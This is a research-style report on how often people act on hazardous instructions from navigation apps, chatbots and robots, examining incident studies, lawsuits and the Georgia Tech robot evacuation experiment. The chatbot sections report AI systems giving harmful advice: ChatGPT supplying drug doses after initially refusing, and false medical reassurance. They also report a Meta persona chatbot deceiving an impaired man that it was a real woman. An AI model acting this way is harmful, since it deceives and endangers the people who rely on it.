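# Do people follow hazardous instructions from AI systems? Evidence on compliance with dangerous automated advice

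## What counts as following a dangerous instruction

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. The bromide poisoned him. He came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

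Machines have advised people on risky matters for decades. Navigation devices direct drivers, monitoring systems prompt pilots, and prescribing software warns doctors about drugs. More recently, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to answer questions on almost anything in ordinary prose. All of these systems make mistakes, some of which are dangerous. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

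The question is therefore how likely a person is to act on a hazardous instruction once a machine has issued it, written P(act | hazardous instruction). An estimate of total harm also needs to include how often the machine issues such instructions and how often following one injures somebody. The conditional probability is the part that depends on human behaviour, so testing the machine alone will not reveal it.

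### The main terms

A hazardous instruction is advice or a command from a machine that would probably injure someone or cause serious loss if a person followed it. Advice to do nothing can qualify. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) concerns Bowen Wan, a woman with severe epilepsy who died after tapering her medicine with ChatGPT's help and whose parents are suing its maker, OpenAI. ChatGPT also reassured her about warning signs. A person follows that kind of reassurance by not seeking help, so an observer may see no action.

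The rate of following is the share of people given a piece of advice who act on it or say they would. It means little unless the reader knows which people or occasions make up the denominator.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The usual formal definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it (Skitka, *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks). In a commission error, someone does the wrong thing because the machine advised it.

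Only commission errors bear directly on the rate at which people follow instructions, because in an omission error the machine gave no instruction to follow. A commission error can still consist of leaving something out. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which software gave medical students false alarms about safe medicines. A student who believed the alarm and left out the medicine made a commission error.

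Skitka's commission errors include both following the machine without checking the other instruments and following it despite seeing that the instruments contradict it. A warning to double-check might help in the first case but not the second.

Overreliance means accepting machine advice when it is wrong. This is a much broader category than following a dangerous instruction. For example, someone who gives up the right answer to a physics puzzle on a chatbot's advice has relied on it too much but is in no danger. Most of the relevant experiments measure overreliance, so their results apply to hazardous instructions only by inference.

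### Trust, intention and action

Trusting a machine, intending to follow it and acting on its advice are different things, though researchers and journalists often write as if they were the same. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour they can observe. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, makes this distinction and traces it to earlier work by Lee and See. However, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that studies often used reliance as a proxy for trust or treated the two as identical. Jones and colleagues also write about how often people "trust" an assistant, when they counted how often participants ended up with the answer it had argued for.

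Trusting a system and following its advice do not always go together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A driver lost at night with a navigation device she dislikes is in a similar position. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Giving to charity is very different from taking a medicine, but the result is a good reason not to use trust surveys to estimate how often people follow advice.

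Intention sits between the two. A stated intention is what a participant says she would do, not what someone observes her doing. People may say they would go to the emergency department but stay home because going would take an evening and perhaps bring a large bill, so stated intentions can overstate how often people follow advice. They could also understate it, if people tell a researcher that they would check a chatbot's advice first but don't when they are at home and in pain. A following rate based on stated intentions should always be labeled as such, because its error may vary in direction and size.

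### Why nobody can measure the rate directly

Ethics boards do not let researchers expose people to real danger, so experimenters use substitutes instead of giving people a dangerous instruction and counting how many obey.

Some studies use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous instruction. Jones and colleagues had chatbots argue for wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability, so the worst outcome was that a participant answered incorrectly. Their ethics board approved the work, the consent form said that the study involved some deception, and participants received a full explanation afterwards.

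Other researchers invent the situation. The prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues used fictional patients, though one of the errors planted in their prescriptions could have killed a real patient. Skitka gave participants written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. A third approach is to simulate an emergency, so that people believe for a few minutes that something has gone wrong while the experimenters keep them safe. This approach comes closest to producing real fear but is the hardest to arrange.

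Each substitute distorts the rate, some upward and some downward. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on a machine when a correct answer is worth a lot to them, which suggests that low-stakes tasks overstate how readily people follow advice that could hurt them. Participants may also assume, correctly, that a university will not let them come to harm, which could make them more willing to comply. But experimenters often tell people to be careful, which could lower the rate. Few people get such a reminder just before they act on a chatbot's answer at home, whereas Lyell and colleagues asked students to treat the cases as real patients and told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

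The frequency of bad advice is artificial as well. The monitoring aid in Skitka's main experiment gave correct directives 94% of the time. In a radiology experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, the supposed AI was right for the first ten mammograms and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Jones and colleagues set some assistants to be wrong every time. People who see a machine fail repeatedly may grow wary of it, so a compliance rate from one of these experiments does not apply to a product that gives dangerous advice once in ten thousand answers.

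Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

Incident reports have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The danger in them is real, but they record almost only people who complied. A driver who is told to turn right onto a boat ramp and stays on the road files no report. Ten reports of cars in the water could come from ten bad instructions or ten thousand, so incident reports can't show how often people follow dangerous instructions. They do show that some people follow them, and what kinds of advice those people have obeyed.

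It may be unclear whether the AI gave an instruction at all. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw their patient's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of the chatbot what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. The man had studied nutrition at college and regarded what he was doing as a personal experiment. The case would count as following a hazardous instruction only if he was following advice about his diet, and he may instead have turned a fact about chemistry into a diet by himself.

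### The denominator problem

Suppose 300 people start a task with the help of a chatbot that recommends a harmful step. One hundred finish the task, and 30 of those carry out the harmful step. The compliance rate is 30% among people who finished the task, or 10% among everyone who started it.

The correct rate depends on when and why the other 200 people stopped. If they stopped because the recommendation alarmed them, they received the hazardous instruction and declined it, so they belong in the denominator and the rate is 10%. If they got bored and left before the recommendation appeared, they never received it, and the rate is 30%. If half left before it appeared and half after, the rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. If a study does not report when people dropped out, any of these rates could be correct.

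The unit of counting matters just as much. In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave each participant six wrong prompts that contradicted gauges the participants knew to be accurate. Participants obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six prompts, or 65%. All but one participant obeyed at least once, and 23% obeyed every time. The compliance rate could therefore be reported as 65% of prompts, nearly 100% of participants if obeying once is enough, or 23% if they had to obey every time. The unit is even harder to define in conversations with chatbots. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times. A gradual reduction in a drug, discussed over many exchanges, could count as one instruction or dozens.

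People also make mistakes without software advice, so not every error made after bad advice can be attributed to it. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students left out the safe medicine in 7.4% of cases when they had no advice and in 64.3% when the software gave a false alarm. The false alarm therefore added about 57 percentage points to the error rate.

Researchers disagree about how to count people who were already wrong before they received the advice. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who receive wrong advice, 40 have already made the same mistake and stick with it. Of the 60 who were right, 15 switch to the wrong decision. The traditional measure that Raees and Papangelis describe counts everyone who ends up agreeing with the wrong advice, which gives 55 out of 100. A newer measure, from Schemmer and colleagues, counts only people who were right to begin with, which gives 15 out of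 60, or 25%. Ten of the 22 reviewed experiments use the first approach and ten use the second, so their headline numbers are often not comparable. For someone who wants to know how much extra harm the machine causes, the relevant figure is the 15 people who switched out of all 100 who received the advice.

### Hidden errors and visible absurdities

In June 2026, a 70-year-old woman in Seattle drove onto an elevated light-rail track and told police that she had been following her GPS (Carscoops, *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks*, 2026). Most people would say that the danger of driving onto a railway track is obvious, but the man who ate sodium bromide had no easy way to see the danger, since it is a salt with a name much like sodium chloride, or table salt.

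The difference is obviousness, meaning how easily the person receiving the advice could see, with the knowledge they have, that it is wrong or dangerous. Obviousness therefore depends on the person as well as the advice. A toxicologist would have questioned the advice on seeing the word bromide. Officers found the Seattle driver extremely confused and slow to answer questions, so she may not have noticed what a passer-by would have seen at once. Her state also makes it hard to say how much the device had to do with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave participants a hiring algorithm that was biased against some applicants, and about 60% of them did not report noticing the bias when asked.

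Researchers have to measure how obviously wrong the advice was separately from whether people followed it, for instance by asking a second group to judge the advice. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it assumes that anyone who followed the advice found it plausible. Having the contradicting evidence on the screen doesn't show that the error was obvious either. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

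Hidden and visible errors need separate estimates because people follow them for different reasons. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose AI system puts the chance of a certain diagnosis at 76%. She believes the system is more accurate than the average heart specialist, and the diagnosis fits the symptoms, but it is wrong and the treatment is very risky for this patient. Holm and colleagues argue that even a conscientious doctor may predictably act on such advice, whereas one who accepts advice that is "very obviously flawed" could be negligent. When the error is hidden, people should follow the bad advice about as often as they follow the same system's good advice, since they cannot tell the two apart. When the error is obvious, following the advice needs another explanation,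 such as inattention, confusion or an unwillingness to overrule the system.

The average following rate across hidden and visible errors mostly reflects how common each kind is. If 80% of people followed hidden errors and 5% followed visible ones, the average would be 42.5% for a system whose errors were evenly split between the two. If 90% of the errors were hidden, the average would rise to 72.5%, even though people responded to each kind as before. This probably matters more as systems improve, because developers can find and remove absurd answers more easily than plausible ones.

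### The kinds of evidence

The evidence includes incident reports from the press, medical journals and public databases. In some experiments, robots gave people strange or unsafe instructions. In others, pilots and doctors received wrong machine advice in simulators and on test cases. Members of the public have made medical decisions about invented patients with help from machines, and have discussed questions with chatbots that argued for wrong answers. In surveys and follow-up studies, people report what they did after consulting a chatbot. Researchers have also run trials to test whether people act differently after training, feedback, a specific warning or a general disclaimer attached to the advice, such as a reminder that the system is not a doctor.

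## Incident reports: navigation devices and chatbots

Drivers have followed satellite navigation into trouble often enough that it has a nickname, "death by GPS". For *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) contacted police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two US federal safety agencies, among others, but found no database of such cases. They used newspaper reports instead, as public-health researchers had already done for other rare events that officials do not count separately, such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

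### 158 accidents in the newspapers

The team searched LexisNexis, a database of news articles, for English-language stories published in 2010 or later. After refining their search terms over several rounds, they had 408 relevant articles. Two researchers read every article and removed duplicate coverage of the same accident and the many opinion columns about bad directions in general. This left 158 stories, each about a different incident.

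Two coders, both trained in geography and computer science, then classified each story by how serious the incident was, what kind of accident it was, the weather, the road surface, whether the driver was local, whether the article mentioned distraction, and what had gone wrong with the technology. Both coded the same 40 articles to test their agreement. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 and was 0.79 for technological cause. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree. The coders usually classified an article the same way, but the article itself could be wrong. They knew only what a reporter had written, and the reporter may have known only what the driver told the police.

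The stories described 52 deaths, including those of two children. Fatal incidents made up 28% of the collection and incidents with serious injuries another 15%. In the rest, people damaged property, got into legal trouble or lost a lot of time. One group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, but ended up in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

Crashes accounted for 90 of the 158 incidents. In 51 of them (32% of all incidents), a single vehicle hit something, most often a wall, building or guardrail on a road that was too narrow. Low bridges were another common obstacle. The remaining incidents were 31 strandings (20%), 25 long detours, seven cases of driving on the wrong side of the road and five of trespassing.

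The crashes in the collection are unusual. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of them but only 15% of a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Collisions with walls, buildings, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of the collection and less than 2% of the police sample. If navigation devices had merely been present when people crashed, the two sets should look more alike. However, some of the difference probably comes from how newspapers choose stories. They may report a lorry stuck under a bridge because of its satnav but ignore a driver who followed the satnav into an ordinary rear-end collision. Lin and colleagues call this newsworthiness bias and warn that it may also have inflated the share of fatal incidents.

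### Bad directions and distraction

The total of 52 deaths "associated with" navigation is too high to use as a count of people killed by following directions, because many of the deaths had little to do with obeying a device. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, and Lin and colleagues found a statistically significant link between distraction and more serious outcomes. In five of the 21, people were using a feature they did not need for driving. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. That driver was not following any instruction, so the death can't be used to estimate P(act | hazardous instruction).

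The coding of technological causes is more useful here. The articles gave enough information to identify a cause in about 120 of the 158 incidents. In 30 of these, the map lacked correct information about the physical road, such as its width or surface. The paper's summary reports this share as "over 24%", but it is 19% of all 158 incidents. Missing or wrong clearance heights contributed to another 17. Missing or incorrect road attributes of all kinds, including traffic rules and closures, contributed to 64 incidents, or 53% of those with an identifiable cause.

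In most of these cases the road existed. The map showed where it ran but not that it was unpaved, or that its bridge was too low for a lorry, so the software treated it like any other road. Lin and colleagues suggest that mapping companies have been adding roads faster than the information needed to route people along them safely. Drivers hear the resulting instruction in the same tone as the hundreds of correct ones before it. A British family in the collection took a dirt road in Australia as a shortcut and were stranded for four days after heavy rain turned it to mud. A Canadian couple who chose the "shortest" route through Nevada were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

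The coders could not tell whether the people involved were local in 37% of incidents. Of the rest, 78% involved people from outside the area. People use navigation more when they are away from home, so outsiders would make up most of the list even if they obeyed bad directions no more readily than locals. Still, the figure fits some drivers' explanations. One who had driven into a swamp told a reporter, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

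### Why Lin and colleagues do not simply blame the driver

Witnesses in the news stories often asked how anyone could have failed to notice the water or the road signs. Lin and colleagues argue against blaming "these incidents on users and users alone," though they concede that doing so is tempting. They say interface designers should expect human error and build systems that make it less likely, especially when the errors can kill. They also note that in many of the incidents, the device had put the driver in a position where the mistake was easy to make.

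In one incident in the collection, a driver arrived at night at a junction where a freeway ramp ran right beside a railway track. He heard an instruction to turn right and turned onto the rails. A train destroyed his car ten kilometres later, but he jumped out in time. The researchers think that a feature called map matching probably made this worse. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so the software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map. If the driver had checked the screen, he would probably have seen his car on the road. In another case, a woman driving at night was told to take the first left at a roundabout. That was a freeway exit ramp, and she died driving along it in the wrong direction.

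In these examples, the device contributed, but the driver may have too. Lin and colleagues give detailed counts of technological failures but do not count how many drivers had passed a sign or a barrier, so their figures cannot show how much blame belongs to each.

They also criticise the usual safeguard, a message telling drivers to pay attention to their surroundings when the device starts up. They write that "blanket warnings like these" are known to be ineffective, citing a 2001 guide to writing error messages. The claim may be correct, but they did not test it themselves, which would take a controlled trial.

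### Hazards the driver could not see

The reports since 2023 give enough detail, in some cases, to ask what the driver could have seen before it was too late.

In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh drove off a bridge that floods had partly destroyed. Police believed that Google Maps had led them there. *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* (BBC, 2024) reported that there were no barricades or signs. Local people knew about the bridge and avoided it, but the men came from elsewhere. *India investigates Google Maps after car plunges off broken bridge* (The Independent, 2024) put the accident at around 10 a.m., but *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off'* (Heren, 2024) described a foggy night. The driver might have seen the gap from some way off in daylight, but almost certainly not at night in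 fog. The police complaint named four road engineers and an unidentified Google official, and Google said it was cooperating with the investigation.

In a similar case in the United States, Philip Paxson drowned in September 2022 when his car went off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina on the way home from his daughter's birthday party. His family sued Google, alleging that he was following Google Maps and that the company knew about the collapse (Fortune, 2023). According to Hannah Schoenbaum of the Associated Press, the court filing includes emails from a local resident who had told Google about the bridge two years earlier, and a reply from Google that it was reviewing her suggestion. Google expressed sympathy and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit. State troopers had found no barriers or warning signs at the site.

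*Collision between a car and a train at Level Crossing XM190, Mayo* (2024), the official inquiry by the Railway Accident Investigation Unit, gives a clearer account of how a passenger train hit a car in Ireland in September 2023. The car's driver had taken a wrong turn, and his satnav rerouted him over an unattended crossing on a country road, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Car that collided with Mayo train was sent down country road* (2024). Users must close the crossing's gates behind them, but the previous user had not. The investigators concluded that this was the main cause, according to JOE (2024), and also cited the motorists' unfamiliarity with the crossing. A crossing with open gates can look like a safe road to someone who doesn't know it. The satnav's instruction was ordinary, and became hazardous only because someone else had left the gates open.

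In Rio de Janeiro, some drivers can miss a hazard that is obvious to others on the same street. Gangs control some of the city's favelas, poor districts that often begin just off a main road, and gunmen at the entrances may mistake an unfamiliar car for a rival's. In December 2024, Gastón Burlón, an Argentine tourist driving his family to the statue of Christ the Redeemer, followed his GPS into one. Armed youths signalled him to stop, and when he accelerated in fear, they shot him, as Royo Gual (2025) recounts in *El riesgo de usar GPS en Brasil*. Two weeks later a Brazilian visitor, Diely da Silva Maia, died in a similar shooting after her Uber driver followed his GPS into another favela. In both cases, the driver had already followed the directions by the time anyone in the car could see the danger.

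Residents know how to enter such a district. *In Rio de Janeiro, a wrong turn leads from paradise to peril* (eNCA, 2025) reports that one told the AFP news agency that drivers should go no faster than 20 km/h, with the windows open, the headlights on and a hazard light flashing. Royo Gual found that the victims tend to be tourists or Uber drivers who do not know the city, and that taxi drivers make this mistake less often. Newshub (2016) reported an earlier case, in which gunmen killed an Italian motorcyclist, Roberto Bardella, after his GPS led him into Morro dos Prazeres, the favela where Burlón was shot eight years later.

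Fogo Cruzado, a group that monitors gun violence, counted 19 people shot in Rio in 2024, five of them fatally, after civilians or police officers entered favelas by accident. This was the highest figure since the group began counting in 2016. The figure covers every accidental entry, including those that didn't involve a navigation app, so it is an upper limit on the number of people shot after an app gave bad directions.

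A 2019 city law requires navigation apps to alert drivers who are entering a risky area. Royo Gual reports that compliance is voluntary in practice and that the law does not define a risky area. Some residents object that warnings stigmatise their neighbourhood. Google, which owns Google Maps and Waze, declined to comment on drivers being sent into dangerous areas.

### Hazards in plain view

The woman who drove onto a light-rail track in Seattle in June 2026 could have seen the rails, although police found her very confused. In other cases, nothing suggests that the driver was impaired.

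In November 2023, a woman following spoken directions from her satnav drove at speed the wrong way down an exit slip road at Little Brickhill, in England. She hit a car on the A5 head-on. She and the other driver, Tracey Haybittle, died, according to the coroner's report *Tracey Haybittle*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Google noted in its response to the coroner that the junction had "No Entry" painted on the road and a red "No Entry" sign on each side. Police attending the crash saw three other vehicles try to drive the wrong way down the same slip road, Highways News reported in *Sat navs*.

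This makes it hard to blame the accident on one person's carelessness. Many drivers still made the mistake after the road authority took further measures to prevent it. Police enquiries and information from the public suggested that spoken directions were confusing people. The BBC reported in *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash* that Apple and Google had since changed their wording, though Google said it was unclear whether its app had been involved. Apple's new directions tell westbound drivers to continue straight at the overpass and turn right once they are on it.

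The satnav may have announced a right turn so early that drivers took the first one they came to, which was the exit road. The instruction would then have been correct on the map but hazardous as drivers understood it. Anyone measuring how often drivers follow directions would have to decide whether these drivers had followed theirs or misunderstood them.

In August 2025, a family in Rajasthan was travelling home in a van carrying nine people when they reached the flooded Banas river at around midnight. Police stationed there advised them not to cross because of the current. The driver then took another route shown by Google Maps, over a damaged bridge, where the van got stuck and the river carried it away, the Lokmat Times reported in *Rajasthan* (2025). Five people survived. Rescuers had recovered three bodies and were still looking for a girl at the time of the report.

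It is less clear how much the driver could see. NDTV reported in *3 Killed As Family Van Swept Away In River* that the second bridge had been closed for several months, while Godha (2025) reported in *Rajasthan Tragedy* that it had been closed for three years. NDTV wrote that the driver had gone onto it "unknowingly" but also quoted a police superintendent who said that every crossing was closed and that the driver had already driven over another closed bridge. It was dark, and he may not have been able to see the damage, but he knew that the river was in flood and that the police thought it unsafe to cross. He may have thought that their advice applied only to the first crossing and that he was following it by taking the app's alternative.

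In some accidents, drivers can see part of the danger but not all of it. In October 2026 two men following Google Maps fell into the Ganges in their car near Unnao, in Uttar Pradesh, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). One swam to the bank, and the driver was still missing 22 hours later. There were few warning signs, but the river had eroded the road in six places, leaving only a strip of bare earth along one stretch. A driver could see that the road was bad without knowing that the next part of it had gone. Similarly, the motorists whom Google Maps sent along a dirt track in the Mojave desert in November 2023, on their way back from Las Vegas, could see the dirt but not how far it went on or what it would do to their cars. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that Google apologised, but that a sheriff in Arizona issued a new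 warning about the app in the summer of 2026.

Minor cases of drivers ignoring signs seem to be common. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) reports in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* that cars and delivery vans regularly get stuck on a steep gravel path in Herisau, Switzerland, that is closed to vehicles. Most of these cases are known only because residents complained.

### Advice from chatbots

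A driver on the wrong road usually finds out within minutes, but the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide took it for three months. He had read about the harms of salt and bought the bromide online. Blood tests confirmed the poisoning, showing a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range, but the chatbot's advice is unconfirmed because his doctors never saw the conversation. After a car accident, an investigator can often re-enter the journey to see what route the device gives. Asking a chatbot the same question again shows only what it might have said, because its answers may vary and its developer replaces the model every few months.

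False reassurance can do as much damage as a wrong instruction. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a patient who relied on the chatbot to interpret his symptoms. Its explanation was wrong, and he put off getting treatment. He had suffered a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that often precedes a stroke. He had no obvious way to spot the mistake, because doing so required the medical knowledge he was asking for.

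Better records exist for Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian who died of an overdose in 2025. The San Francisco news site SFGate reported in January 2026 that he had been asking ChatGPT about recreational drugs for about 18 months. In the logs its reporters saw, the chatbot refused at first but later gave him advice on doses. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Nelson knew that drugs were dangerous and seems to have used the chatbot partly to reduce the danger, but he could not easily judge whether a particular answer was right. The logs show what advice he received, but not how closely he followed it on the night he died or what he would have taken without it.

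There is little evidence that anyone has acted on a chatbot's advice about foraging. A widely repeated story from 2024 about a British family poisoned after using an AI-written mushroom guide comes from an anonymous Reddit post. In a better documented case that year, the news site 404 Media reported that an AI chatbot added to a Facebook group for mushroom hunters had described a dangerous species as edible and suggested ways to cook it. Members of the group recognised the mistake, and nobody was harmed. This is one of the few reports of people receiving a hazardous instruction and rejecting it, and it exists because the exchange took place in front of experienced foragers, who could not have corrected an answer given to someone asking alone.

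Travel advice has mostly led to smaller mishaps. The BBC's *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* (2025) describes two tourists in Peru who were about to hike alone to a canyon that does not exist. They had already paid about $160 to reach the start of the route when a local guide overheard them and explained the danger of being lost at that altitude without a phone signal. A couple in Japan climbed a mountain to see the sunset and got stuck at the top because ChatGPT had given them the wrong closing time for the cable car. The couple could have checked the timetable, but it would have been harder for the tourists in Peru to confirm that the canyon did not exist.

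Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot in New York, Reuters reported in August 2025. The chatbot, which had the persona of a young woman, had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries. The chat carried a notice that its messages were AI-generated, and his wife had begged him not to go. A stroke years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and the deception would have been obvious to most people. Meta declined to comment on his death.

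### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued over the part they say chatbots played in a death, but their claims remain allegations unless a court finds them proved. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him to end his life. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, arguing that Raine had misused the product, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

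Both accounts could be partly true, because a long conversation can contain both good and dangerous advice. A user who ignored nearly all of the dangerous advice would have a very low following rate per message, even if the last piece contributed to his death. A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, which matters given OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts.

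Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that he had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. Her case depends more on months of conversation than on any one instruction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The suit over Bowen Wan, who tapered her epilepsy medicine with ChatGPT's help, involves a more definite course of action.

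### What the reports leave out

These cases show that people sometimes carry out hazardous instructions, including some whose danger they could have seen. This can happen when a stranger lacks local knowledge, when a screen confirms a mistake, or when a driver who has been warned off one route trusts the device to find another. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often people follow such instructions, because almost nobody reports having ignored bad advice.

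Even the number of people harmed is uncertain, because both available counts come from news reports. Newsworthiness bias inflates the number of strange and fatal cases. Lin and colleagues also point to survivor bias, which lowers the count. If a driver dies alone and nobody finds out that a device was giving directions, the accident is never counted. Of their articles, 97% came from five English-speaking countries. A later study by a team that included Lin's co-author Johannes Schöning also searched English-language news and found 90 cases of traffic disruption between 2010 and 2023, according to the SNSF.

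Publicity can also make one event look like many. The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, groups about 20 articles from February 2025 on the shootings in Rio, many of them versions of the same AFP story in different languages. Counting headlines would give about 20 incidents, while the database has one entry, which covers several shootings.

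None of the reports give the number of drivers whom the app directed onto a broken bridge or a flooded road, so they can't be used to calculate how often drivers follow hazardous directions. The total number of users or searches is not a substitute, because nearly all searches produce safe directions. The BBC reported that Google Maps had around 60 million active users in India and handled about 50 million searches a day. A handful of deaths a year among billions of searches would be a very low rate of harm per search, even if most drivers who received hazardous directions followed them.

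It would probably be possible to measure how often drivers follow hazardous directions from navigation devices. Google already uses location signals from people's phones to measure traffic, so it may be able to tell how many drivers received a route over a particular bridge and how many turned back before reaching it. At a junction like Little Brickhill, a roadside camera could count the wrong turns, although it would not show which drivers were using a satnav. Compliance is harder for chatbot companies to measure because they have a record of the advice, but what the person does next usually happens away from the screen.

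## Experiments with robots that give strange or unsafe instructions

Experimenters know who received a bad instruction, so they can count the people who ignored it, which accident reporters cannot do. Several teams have used robots for this, partly because a robot can give instructions that look wrong, such as to leave a smoky building by an unfamiliar route or to pour orange juice into a plant pot.

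### A fire alarm at Georgia Tech

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The volunteers, mostly students, received $10 each and did not know there would be an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers said participants would follow a robot to a conference room and take a reading test there, and that the team was also testing how well the robot could guide people.

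The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. It led 13 participants straight to the conference room and took another 13 into the wrong room first, where it circled twice. According to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a news release from the institute where Robinette worked, artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm while each participant sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

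All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

The rate at which people followed the robot depends on who is counted. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reported that two other people never left the room and that the researchers removed two more from the study. Someone who never opened the door may not have seen the robot pointing, and so may not have received the instruction. If the two who stayed in the room did see it, the rate was 26 of 28, or 93%. Even if the rate was 26 of 26, the usual 95% confidence interval includes true rates as low as 87% among similar people.

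A bigger problem is that the instruction was plausible. The back exit was a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway through which the participants had entered. A fire warden might have pointed the same way. The reason to distrust the robot was its earlier failure, which only half the participants had seen. The experiment also had no group that met the smoke without a robot, so it can't show how much the robot changed people's routes. Wagner notes in a slide presentation, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that people tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, so the robot probably changed most participants' routes.

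### The dark room

The team then ran three small exploratory groups to find out what would make people stop following the robot. In the first, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant it was broken, but it was working again when the alarm sounded. In the second, it stayed where it had broken down and pointed from there. In the third, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway and no visible way out.

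| Group | People | Followed the robot | Stayed beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down earlier | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Still stuck during the alarm | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table's rows add up to the totals Robinette gave in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), a later summary by the same group, says that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, while the table gives 26. The difference changes nothing important, though one person has a large effect on the percentages in groups this small.

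The dark room is the only part of the experiment in which participants could see that the instruction itself was bad, and two of the six followed it there. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%, so the true rate is very uncertain. The paper's abstract reports that most people did not take the safe way out, which is correct because it also counts the two who stood next to the robot until the experimenters fetched them. Waiting in the smoke might have killed them in a real fire, but they did not do what the robot told them to do. An estimate of P(act | hazardous instruction) should therefore count them separately from the two who squeezed past the furniture.

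News coverage mostly led with the 26-out-of-26 result. The dark-room result instead suggests that many people stop obeying once the instruction looks wrong, though some still obey.

### Mazes, crowds and virtual offices

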